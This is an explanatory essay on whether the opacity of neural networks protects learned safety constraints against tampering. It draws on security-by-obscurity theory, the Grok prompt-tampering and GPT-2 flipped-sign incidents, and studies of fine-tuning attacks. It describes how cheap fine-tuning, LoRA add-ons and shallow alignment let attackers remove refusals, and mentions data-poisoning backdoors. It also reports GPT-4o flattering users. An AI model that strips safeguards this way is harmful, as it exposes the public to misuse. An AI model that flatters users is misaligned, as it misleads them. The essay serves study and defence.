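# Does the opacity of a neural network's internals protect it against tampering?

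## What opacity could protect, and from whom

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large collection of numbers called weights (or parameters). An automatic training process sets the weights, and the networks behind current chatbots have billions of them. Anyone with the file that stores them can read every weight but cannot tell from the numbers what the network does with a given request, or why. Researchers call this difficulty opacity.

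A neural network's safety constraints are stored in its weights. When a developer trains a chatbot to refuse help with a crime, the training slightly changes a great many weights, and no line of code records the rule. Most people who study opacity treat it as a problem, because nobody can inspect a rule they cannot find. But opacity may also offer some protection, because if the people who built the network cannot locate the rule, a saboteur may not be able to either. How much protection this gives depends on what the saboteur can access and whether sabotage requires finding anything.

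### How a network learns

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small calculation loosely modelled on a nerve cell. It takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the total. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model, whose first layers may pick out edges and simple shapes while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These features emerge in training without a programmer choosing them, and they may not match any concept a person would recognise.

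During training, the network produces an output for an example, and a formula scores how wrong the output is. The training program then calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. These values, one per weight, make up the gradient. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to the next example. Computing the gradient for billions of weights takes only a few times as much work as running the network once.

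Developers train models in stages, starting with pretraining, which costs the most. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of responding to users. Post-training is much shorter. It turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not, and it is the source of most refusals.

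Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a collection of X-ray images. It uses the same arithmetic as the original training, whether the owner wants a better radiology assistant or an assistant that no longer refuses requests.

A developer can also constrain a model in writing, for instance through a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) or the formula that calculates rewards in training. Someone who finds the relevant line can reverse such a constraint with one edit. A learned constraint might be safer from tampering because it has no such line.

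### Secret, unreadable and hard to change

People often confuse the secrecy, opacity and tamper resistance of a model's weights. Secrecy means that the attacker does not have the weights. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers has secrecy until someone steals the file. Opacity starts to matter then, because it is the difficulty of understanding how the model works even for someone who has all the weights. Tamper resistance is the effort, in training steps, data or money, needed to undo a safeguard by changing the model.

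How easily something can be read doesn't determine how easily it can be altered. Anyone can read a stone inscription, but altering it takes a chisel and time. An encrypted file is unreadable without the key, but anyone who can write to the disk can ruin it in a second. Changing the file so that it decrypts to a chosen message is much harder, and if the file is well encrypted, it requires the key. Tampering with a network's safety constraint is similarly demanding. Scrambling the network would make it useless, and the attackers who matter want it to still write good code and answer questions well without the constraint. The central question in the dispute is whether they need to be able to read the network to change it in this way.

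### Five kinds of access

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, by the US standards agency NIST (2025), sorts attacks on predictive systems by which of six things the attacker controls: the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at the time of use, and the ability to send queries. A slightly different division is more useful for analyzing tampering with a constraint.

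| What the attacker can do | Who might be in that position | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Any user of a chatbot | Nothing stops the questions, but they leave the weights as they were |
| Read the weights | Someone who downloads a published model or steals an unpublished one | Secrecy until the download or theft, opacity afterwards |
| Write to the weights | The owner of a copy, or an intruder who reaches the file or the memory that holds it | Opacity, if the attacker must know which weights to change |
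| Train the model | The owner of a copy with enough computing power, or the customer of a fine-tuning service | Tamper resistance |
| Corrupt the training data | Anyone whose text a developer collects | The developer's filtering, and the weight of the good examples |

An attacker does not have to work through the rows in order. An intruder who flips bits in a computer's memory may change weights without understanding any of them. The customer of a fine-tuning service sends in examples, and the company computes the gradient and updates its own secret weights, so the customer trains the model without seeing the weights. Someone who plants poisoned pages on the web may get a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger) into a model without any direct access to it. It also matters whose copy the attacker changes. A person needs nobody's permission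 to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, but has to get into somebody else's system to change the copy that other people rely on.

NIST also grades attackers by knowledge. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries return, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture and the training data, and gray-box attackers fall in between. The scale doesn't account for understanding, so someone who has every weight and understands none of them counts as fully informed about the model. This is reasonable because most white-box attacks are calculations on the weights and don't require interpreting them. NIST adds that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no information-theoretic security proofs, meaning proofs that would hold even against unlimited computing power. Engineers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can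 defeat them.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case against obscurity

Military cryptographers faced a version of this problem by 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for a good cipher system. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) renders the famous one as a rule that the system must not depend on secrecy and "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Only the key, a short piece of information that users can replace after a theft, has to be secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put the same idea as "The enemy knows the system being used".

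Security through obscurity is protection that lasts only as long as the attacker does not know how the system works. Hall and colleagues write that hiding a design does help in a technical sense, because attackers first have to work out what they are facing. But they warn that relying on concealment gives an owner a false sense of security. Over the years it also weakens the design, because outsiders cannot help find flaws that an attacker could still discover, and other builders cannot learn from them.

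Their case study is anonymisation. Organisations once put "anonymised" census records, Netflix viewing histories and student data online, believing that nobody could trace the entries back to people, but researchers did. Sceptics had raised doubts well before, but practice changed only after someone demonstrated working attacks, and by then nobody could recall the data. Published weights can't be recalled either, so a developer who releases a model on the assumption that its constraints are too tangled to remove can't withdraw the copies if that assumption fails.

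Until recently the case against obscurity rested almost entirely on experience of this sort. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) support it with a formal model. Hackers in the model choose which system to search for flaws. "Good" hackers report what they find and "bad" ones exploit it. Skill is distributed the same way in both groups, but bad hackers tend to gain more from success. A hacker's chance of finding the flaw first is their skill weight divided by the total skill weight of everyone searching the same system. Examining a closed system takes effort, while examining an open one takes none. This effort deters the hackers with the least to gain, so those who search closed systems are disproportionately bad. Park and Park prove that, given enough hackers, a good hacker is more likely to find the flaw first in any open system than in any closed one, and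 a bad hacker is less likely to.

Opacity adds to the effort of examining a network in just this way, although nobody chose to impose it. Many of the people who make the effort to decode a network's safeguards would therefore probably have something to gain from breaking them. The other half of the argument applies less well to neural networks. Park and Park do not model what happens after a discovery, and assume that reports tend to lead to repairs. A developer can retrain a model and publish a better version, but this does not fix flawed copies that other people have already downloaded. Park and Park also examine only one of several reasons for distrusting obscurity.

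A larger mismatch is that the obscurity security engineers criticize mostly comes from people who know how their system works and keep it secret, whereas a neural network's owners do not know how it works either. Publishing the weights lets many people look, but much of the benefit Hall and colleagues expect from openness depends on those people being able to understand what they see, or at least test it well. Opacity therefore deprives defenders of some of that benefit. Anyone who argues that opacity protects the constraint has to show that it hinders attackers more than it hinders the owners, who need to verify that the constraint is there.

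### The reply that obscurity raises costs

Gene Spafford, a computer scientist who helped popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity" around 1990, has qualified it. In *Security Through Obscurity*, a post for CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University, he argues that one goal of security is to raise the opponent's "work factor", the labour an attack requires. Obscurity does this, and the probing needed to get past it may give the attacker away. He objects to obscurity as the primary protection, because little or no protection is left once the secret is out.

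The computer scientist Ed Felten commented under the same post that we can calculate the odds of someone guessing a random key, but not an algorithm. Each guess at a key of 128 random bits has one chance in 2^128 of being right, and an engineer can decide whether that risk is tolerable. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the chance that a clever team works out next year which neurons in a network produce its refusals.

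In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tries to establish when secrecy works. He starts from two slogans that seem to contradict each other, the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". He then compares how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Under his model, owners should publish when disclosure mainly helps defenders, as open-source programmers assume it does, and keep quiet when it mainly helps attackers, as with the layout of a minefield. Disclosure can also help both sides a good deal, which Swire calls the information-sharing case, or make little difference to either, which he calls the public domain.

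Which case applies depends largely on how close each attack is to a first attempt. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), explains this with a pit covered by leaves. The pit works well on the first trespasser, but it stops working if the same trespasser can come back, learn from the attempt, and tell others where the pit is. Attacks on software usually meet all these conditions. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze for good. An intruder with one copy would probably fail, but an intruder with a stack of copies can try one route after another and post the answer on the internet. A defender can respond by moving the pits between attacks, so that what earlier intruders learned no longer helps.

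Dave Aitel, who finds software flaws professionally, thought even this conceded too much. *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) points out that researchers generally have complete control over the program they are studying. They can run it as often as they like and restore any earlier state, so a trap inside it can't stop them. Swire had replied to an earlier version of this objection, arguing that some programs run on other people's machines, where an attacker doesn't have continuous access to them.

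Aitel's and Swire's accounts closely match the two ways of releasing a model. Someone who has downloaded the weights is in the position Aitel describes, because every failed attempt is private, reversible and without penalty, and the obstacles don't change between attempts. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's servers is in the position Swire had in mind, because the company can log the attempts, close the account and change the model overnight. By Swire's criteria, then, hiding things helps least when the weights are published, which is the one setting where opacity would have to protect the model without any help from secrecy.

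Swire's draft also defines hiddenness as the defender knowing something about the system that the attacker does not, and complete openness as insiders and outsiders knowing the same amount. By this definition, a published network that nobody can read is completely open. His reasons for thinking that secrecy sometimes helps the defender do not automatically extend to such a network, because they concern cases where the defender knows more than the attacker.

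*Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) offers a more radical defence of obscurity that does not need that advantage. Pavlovic observes that modern cryptography stopped assuming decades ago that attackers have unlimited computing power, but still assumes they will find any attack algorithm that exists. He proposes dropping this assumption too. Some programs might be easy to build but hard to analyse, just as some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. He calls making such programs one-way programming, and says it would be a powerful tool if someone achieved it.

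In Pavlovic's argument, opacity protects a system only against attackers who must analyse it to devise an attack. A trained network seems a natural candidate for this protection, because training is routine while working back from the weights to an explanation has proved very hard. But if one general-purpose algorithm can attack nearly every network, an attacker can use it without much programming skill.

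### The positions in dispute

One position is that learned constraints resist corruption because training derives them from many examples and spreads them over many weights, so they can survive damage to a few of either. This resistance would come from redundancy, so it would remain even if someone published a complete and legible account of the network. However, a mechanism spread over many weights is not necessarily redundant, because it may need all of them to work.

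A bolder position is that unreadability is itself a defence, because attackers who cannot tell what to change will fail or need far more resources. Opponents answer that this is only security through obscurity. In their view, opacity delays attackers only until tools for reading networks improve, and it does not delay those whose methods don't require reading the network.

One can accept the claim about redundancy and reject the one about unreadability, and different evidence bears on each. If unreadability protects a network, then progress in interpretability, the research that works out what networks compute, should make tampering easier, and attackers who don't understand the network's internals should mostly fail. If redundancy protects it, a constraint should survive damage of a given size about equally well whether or not anyone has decoded it.

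### Random damage and directed damage

Both claims can sound right and still mislead, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a network refuses a harmful request whenever a certain sum is above zero, and the sum has 10,000 terms of 0.001 each. The total is 10, which is the constraint's margin.

If each of the 10,000 parts receives an independent random error of typical size 0.001, as large as the part itself, most of the errors cancel. Because the variances of independent errors add, the sum typically changes by 0.001 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.1, which is about one percent of the constraint's margin. To erase the constraint, the errors would have to push the sum in the same direction to a degree that never happens in practice. Deleting parts is not much more effective, since the sum is still 5 with half of them gone.

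If errors of the same size all point downwards, the sum falls by 10,000 times 0.001, or 10, and the constraint is gone. That is 100 times the effect of random errors. The ratio is the square root of the number of parts, so with a billion parts, directed changes would have roughly 30,000 times the effect of random ones. Spreading a constraint widely therefore protects it very well against accidents but, by itself, poorly against someone who can adjust all the parts at once and knows which way to change each one.

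Opacity might conceal which way to push each weight. In the example, every part counts in favour of refusal, so the harmful direction is obvious. In a real network, some weights support a behaviour and others oppose it, and looking at them does not reveal which. An attacker who can write to the weights but must guess each sign at random does no better than the random errors, and moves the sum by about 0.1. Opacity does protect against that attacker, reducing the effect by the full factor of 100.

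Gradients let someone tamper with a network without understanding its internals. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise or lower a chosen score, which could measure how reliably the network refuses requests or how well it reads X-rays. Computing the gradient requires the weights, the network's structure and a numerical measure of the behaviour, but no knowledge of what any neuron represents. A person who fine-tunes the safety training out of a published model uses the same method that put it in, with a different target.

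This calculation is simplified, in some ways to the attacker's advantage and in others to the defender's. Weights in a real network interact, so the gradient is accurate only for small changes, and the attacker has to recompute it as the weights move, as ordinary training does. The same weights also serve other purposes, so changing them may damage abilities the attacker wants to keep. An attacker who can change only a few weights is worse off. With ten of the 10,000 parts, each would have to move by 1, a thousand times its normal contribution, unless the real mechanism depends on a few weights far more than on the rest. But an attacker who can train the whole network can still find which way to move the weights, even if the mechanism is unreadable and spread across many of them. A defence against that attacker has to interfere with the gradient itself, for instance by ensuring that following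 it ruins the model's other abilities.

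## Two written rules that were changed: Grok's prompt and a flipped sign

Written constraints are not opaque, so they provide a baseline for judging whether opacity protects learned ones. Two well-documented cases show how written constraints can fail. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, slipped an instruction into the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In 2019 a programming error at OpenAI reversed a sign in the formula that calculated a model's rewards.

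### An unauthorised instruction

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on the social network X, where people can tag it in a post and get a public reply. On Wednesday 14 May 2025 many of these replies turned to unfounded claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question. Newsday (2025) lists exchanges in which users had asked about video games, baseball and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo she had taken at a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots usually vary their answers, but she saw nearly identical points in reply after reply. She concluded that someone had written the response into the system and had made a mistake that triggered it far too often.

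xAI confirmed that someone had tampered with the prompt, in a statement that appears in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got around the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or release the wording.

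The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and many were deleted. xAI did not explain the change until late on Thursday, nearly two days after it was made by Newsday's count.

In the statement, xAI promised extra checks on employees who alter the prompt and a team to monitor Grok's replies around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that records each edit, so that the public could review every change. xAI said it wanted to strengthen trust in Grok. Its silence that week looked worse because Musk had often criticised rival companies for their lack of transparency.

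Outsiders had already caught a bad instruction in February 2025, when X users found a line in Grok's prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had added the line without asking anyone. He said xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that he was glad the company kept its prompts open. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) explains that the users found the line by asking Grok to show its "thought process", whereas in May the public had only the bot's strange replies as evidence.

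### A reversed sign

The second case comes from an early attempt to steer a language model with human judgments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million weights to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Human labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. A second network, the reward model, was trained on these choices to give higher scores to text like the continuations people picked. GPT-2 then produced about two million continuations, and the training program adjusted its weights to make high-scoring text more likely. When the training used 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

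The score that GPT-2 received in training was the reward minus a penalty:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability the model in training gives to that text, and ρ is the probability the original model gives to it. The penalty grows when the model in training gives high probability to text the original would rarely have produced, and β sets the penalty's weight. When the researchers left the penalty out of one experiment, the output degenerated into strings of repeated words.

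While reorganising the code, the team accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. To see the effect, suppose a cheerful continuation has a reward of 2 and a sexually explicit one −2, and each reads naturally enough to incur a penalty of only 0.5.

- With the correct sign, cheerful text scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and explicit text scores −2 − 0.5 = −2.5.
- With the flipped sign, cheerful text scores −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 and explicit text scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

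The flipped sign reversed the ranking, so training made explicit text more likely by the same method that would have made cheerful text more likely. Explicit text ranked highest because the instructions told labellers to treat it as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. GPT-2 soon produced only explicit text, however innocuous the opening passage.

A flipped reward would usually have made the model produce gibberish instead. If the bug had reversed the whole score, the penalty would have become a bonus for unnatural text. Gibberish with a reward of 0 and a penalty of 6 would then have scored 6, compared with 2.5 for the explicit text. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, which in effect cancelled the reversal for that term and kept the model close to natural English. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

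The thousands of human judgments behind the reward gave no protection against the flipped sign. The judgments were noisy, since two labellers agreed on the best of four continuations only about 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Random disagreements largely cancel over thousands of comparisons, but the flipped sign reversed the effect of all of them. Better labels would have made things worse, because flipping the sign of a more accurate reward model rewards more accurately what people dislike.

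The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker halt the production line, so that any labeller could stop a bad run. This implies that labellers could see the problem but couldn't stop the run.

Correcting the sign is quick, but it does not repair a model whose weights have already been trained toward the reversed goal. The team has to discard that model and train again from the original GPT-2. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes such retraining as easy, because there is little human data.

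In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion prompted by the episode, people argue over whether the same mistake could be disastrous in a far more capable system. One participant thinks a system trained from scratch on a reversed goal would most likely fail to learn at all, and that its developers would notice long before it became dangerous. He considers the bug more plausible if developers "slot in" a goal written as a program to a system that is already capable, but he doubts they will build AI that way. GPT-2 falls between the two cases. Its reward came from a learned model, but it could already write fluent English when training on that reward began, so the reversed sign produced fluent text. Today's chatbots are in much the same position when post-training begins.

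### Four measures

Learned behaviour also goes wrong by accident, which allows a rough comparison. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developers had combined several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

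The written rules were easy to alter. One employee changed Grok's prompt for everyone who used the bot on X, and one accidentally flipped sign reversed GPT-2's objective. GPT-4o changed only after a new round of post-training. But companies ordinarily update models this way, and an attacker might need much less, so the GPT-4o case does not show that learned constraints are hard to alter.

Written rules do better on precision, but mostly in their wording. Someone who edits a prompt controls every word of it but has much less control over the resulting behaviour. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. By 11 July 2025, xAI's edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy,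 while answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Similarly, someone who saw the reversed formula in 2019 might have predicted gloomy stories, but not pornography, which came from a line in the labellers' instructions. The GPT-4o update was less precise still, since each change had looked beneficial by itself and nobody had intended the combined effect.

How soon people notice a change seems to depend mainly on how blatant it is. People noticed the tampering with Grok within hours because of its replies about South Africa. The flattery took longer to notice, because OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. It completed the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. A subtler edit to Grok's prompt could have gone unnoticed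 for longer than that, and some backdoors in weights are designed so that no inspection will find them.

Owners can undo a change most reliably when they have kept a clean copy of the text or weights. xAI could put back the old prompt. OpenAI first edited ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the previous version of GPT-4o over about 24 hours. It could restore that version without understanding what had changed in the weights.

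A learned habit is harder to remove when there is no clean version to return to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal that favoured such words. The company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it showed the habit too. OpenAI then added a written instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction could quickly reduce the mentions of goblins, but it left the habit in the weights.

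### Whether readability was the weakness

One could conclude from Grok and GPT-2 that readable rules are weaker than opaque ones, because an attacker who can read a rule knows which words to change and can check that the new version means the opposite of the old one. The usual reply is that readability also let people find and repair both failures quickly, though it helped much more with repairing them than with finding them.

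People discovered the May 2025 incident from Grok's posts, and the researchers discovered the 2019 one from GPT-2's output, rather than by reading the rule. Of these incidents, only the one in February 2025 came to light because outsiders read an instruction. The whole team could have inspected the code that contained the flipped sign, and a participant in the forum discussion guesses that an extra hour of checking would have caught it.

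Publishing the prompts did not prevent the next failure either. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's public prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek cites a 7 July report on the change in The Verge, a technology news site. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler. Anyone could have read the new instruction before the worst posts appeared, but readers could not tell from the text alone how the model would respond to it.

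The line in the published prompt may not have been the whole cause. xAI blamed a software update that had restored discarded instructions, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. Willison (2025) points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that some of the text xAI blamed appears nowhere in the history of its published prompts. The company was updating the public copy by hand. Publishing a prompt lets readers check a system's rules only if the system is running that prompt.

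Many companies do not publish their prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers eight AI developers and credits only Anthropic and xAI with any openness about the prompts of their leading systems. By April 2026, Willison (2026) considered Anthropic the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat products. At other companies, employees may be able to read the rules but users cannot, so users have to judge the system by its output, as they would judge a learned constraint.

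The case for readability is stronger when it comes to repair. Engineers who suspect that a prompt has been altered can compare it with the last approved version and see exactly which words differ. They can also detect tampering with a file of weights by computing a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. But a checksum shows only that the file has changed, and it also changes after legitimate retraining. Even with a full list of the altered weights, engineers would not know what the change does, so they would have to test the new model's behaviour or go back to the old one.

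A written rule that is easy to fix is also easy to change back. xAI withdrew its instruction allowing politically incorrect answers after Grok's Hitler posts, but on 15 July it brought back an earlier prompt that allowed such answers again, according to The Decoder. The record of edits can let people see such a decision, but it can't stop a company from making it.

The failures had little to do with whether the rules were readable. The employee who tampered with Grok needed write access to the prompt, authorized or not, but could add an instruction without studying the existing ones. The programmer who flipped the sign did not mean to change the objective. In both cases a single line governed the system's behaviour everywhere, and no safeguard stopped a bad version from taking effect. A learned constraint avoids this weakness only if it depends on many parts of the network.

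## Safety training undone by a little more training

Fine-tuning can change all of a network's weights together, so a saboteur can use it to remove a constraint spread over many weights, even though there is no single line to rewrite. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly used fine-tuning to remove refusals from chatbots, sometimes for less than a dollar.

### How training reaches a rule that nobody has located

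A fine-tuning example for a chatbot is a request paired with a target answer. The model gives a probability to each token of that answer (a token is a word or part of one), and the loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L = −Σ log p(next token | request, answer so far)

Training changes the weights to lower L, which makes the target answers more likely. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) describes its attacks with the same formula. The formula has no term for safety or for where the network stores anything.

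The formula also concentrates training on whatever makes the target answers unlikely. Suppose a target answer begins with "Sure", and safety training has cut the probability of that opening to 0.001. The loss on this token is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, while a later token with a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1. Training pushes up the network's raw score for each target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.999 for "Sure" and 0.1 for the later token. The weights that do most to suppress "Sure" therefore tend to get the largest corrections, even though nobody knows which weights they are.

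### The first attacks

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models to undo their safety training. Anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo secret but let customers fine-tune the model by uploading examples. The researchers trained each model on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, then tried 330 other forbidden requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share of answers scored 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama 2. With 100 training examples, the share for Llama 2 reached 80.0%.

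The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's checks on uploaded data did not stop it. The checks also failed to flag another set of ten examples, which contained nothing harmful but trained the model to put obedience first. Training on that set raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on 100 harmful examples, which took an hour on one GPU. They then tested the models on 200 questions from three categories of misuse that the training had left out. The original models broke the rules on 0% to 25.5% of the questions, and the altered ones on 98% to 99.5%. Although the examples were all in English, the safeguards of Llama 2 13B Chat also failed in Chinese and French. Its average score on six tests of ability fell only from 55.8 to 55.1.

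A larger model was no harder to change. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. This cut its refusal rate on 783 harmful requests from 95% to 0.6%. Its scores on two general tests each rose by 0.01.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer that multiplied its input x by a grid of weights W now computes Wx + BAx, and training changes only B and A. If W is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, B and A might hold 20,000 between them, or 2% as many. The weights that produced the refusals stay in place, but the addition overrides their effect, so an attacker doesn't have to find or change them.

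The cost had fallen further by 2024, when *Badllama 3* reported removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The result is an add-on of less than 100 megabytes that later attackers can download and attach to their own copy of the model, without learning how to remove the safety training themselves.

### Erosion without an attacker

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. The share of worst-scored answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A school that adapted a model for its pupils could weaken the safeguards this way without noticing.

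Almost every example in an ordinary fine-tuning collection like Alpaca rewards going ahead with a request, so the effects on refusal can add up, whereas random damage mostly cancels out over thousands of weights. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found comparable damage whether they chose examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples with little conflict, or examples at random. This is evidence against an earlier explanation that blamed a few unusual, high-conflict examples. In the worst case, 100 harmless examples raised a model's attack success rate from almost zero to 85.7%.

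Models differ greatly in how well their safety training withstands fine-tuning on harmless data. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning several models on 400 harmless conversations. Four lost safety training that the researchers had added by a new method, and one of these went from 0.09 to 0.83 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3 8B Instruct, with Meta's own safety training, ended at only 0.12. But when at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, every model scored between 0.66 and 0.87. Harmless data is therefore an unreliable way to remove a commercially trained model's safety training, while harmful data has worked on nearly every model that researchers have tried.

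### Measurements in 2026

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, *TamperBench*. They tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, and searched for the most damaging version of each attack on each model. Five of the models had extra defences against tampering. Their harmfulness scale also runs from 0 to 1, and an answer scores highly only if it is specific and convincing as well as compliant. For every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74. In smaller trials on larger models, Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, both slightly higher than the 8-billion-weight models from the same families under the same kind of attack.

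Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The condition matters because an attacker can easily damage a model's abilities while trying to remove its safety training. When the researchers dropped the condition, the version of Qwen3 8B that looked most harmful scored 18% on the test, down from 59%. Refusal rates alone can also mislead, though less seriously. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that fine-tuned models often comply with a request and still give a safe answer.

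Attackers need less and less data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes, and *Fool's Gold* (2026) mentions a newer method that starts from a single prompt. TamperBench leaves out the largest open models, and nobody seems to have published an equally thorough test of the open models of late 2026, but no results so far suggest that size protects a model.

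Companies that keep their weights secret can limit who trains their models. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the largest model that the public could fine-tune through OpenAI's service in June 2026 was GPT-4.1, which was far from the company's strongest. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds that a company can withdraw a model altered through its service, whereas safety tests on a published model reveal little about how its altered copies will behave. These protections come from controlling access, so they would work just as well for a model whose internals were fully understood.

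### The first few words of an answer

Five or six weight updates can undo months of safety work. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this can happen because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest almost as it was. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Safety training would be fragile if nearly all of its protection came from making the model unlikely to begin a harmful answer. For example, if a model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and, once it has begun, finishes it with probability 0.9, it gives the whole answer with probability 0.0009 and looks safe. An attacker who raises the chance of beginning to 0.9 gets the full answer 81% of the time, without changing the chance of finishing.

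Several experiments support the account. Llama 2 7B Chat began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with an apology and a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, so the opening alone made the model look almost as safe as a safety-trained one. When they instead supplied the chat model with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

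Fine-tuning attacks exploit the same weakness. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens, where the loss was highest. To test whether these tokens mattered, the researchers repeated the training with a penalty for changing the predictions, mainly those for the first five tokens. The attack then succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A company could build this penalty into its fine-tuning service, but anyone with a downloaded copy of the model could train without it.

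Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to change more than the opening of its answers. People who write example answers do not start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. If a model learning by trial and reward always opens with a refusal, it never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so it is never penalised for it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, two standard training methods leave the later tokens close to the base model's. Other methods can affect later tokens more. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), presenting the training examples in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens.

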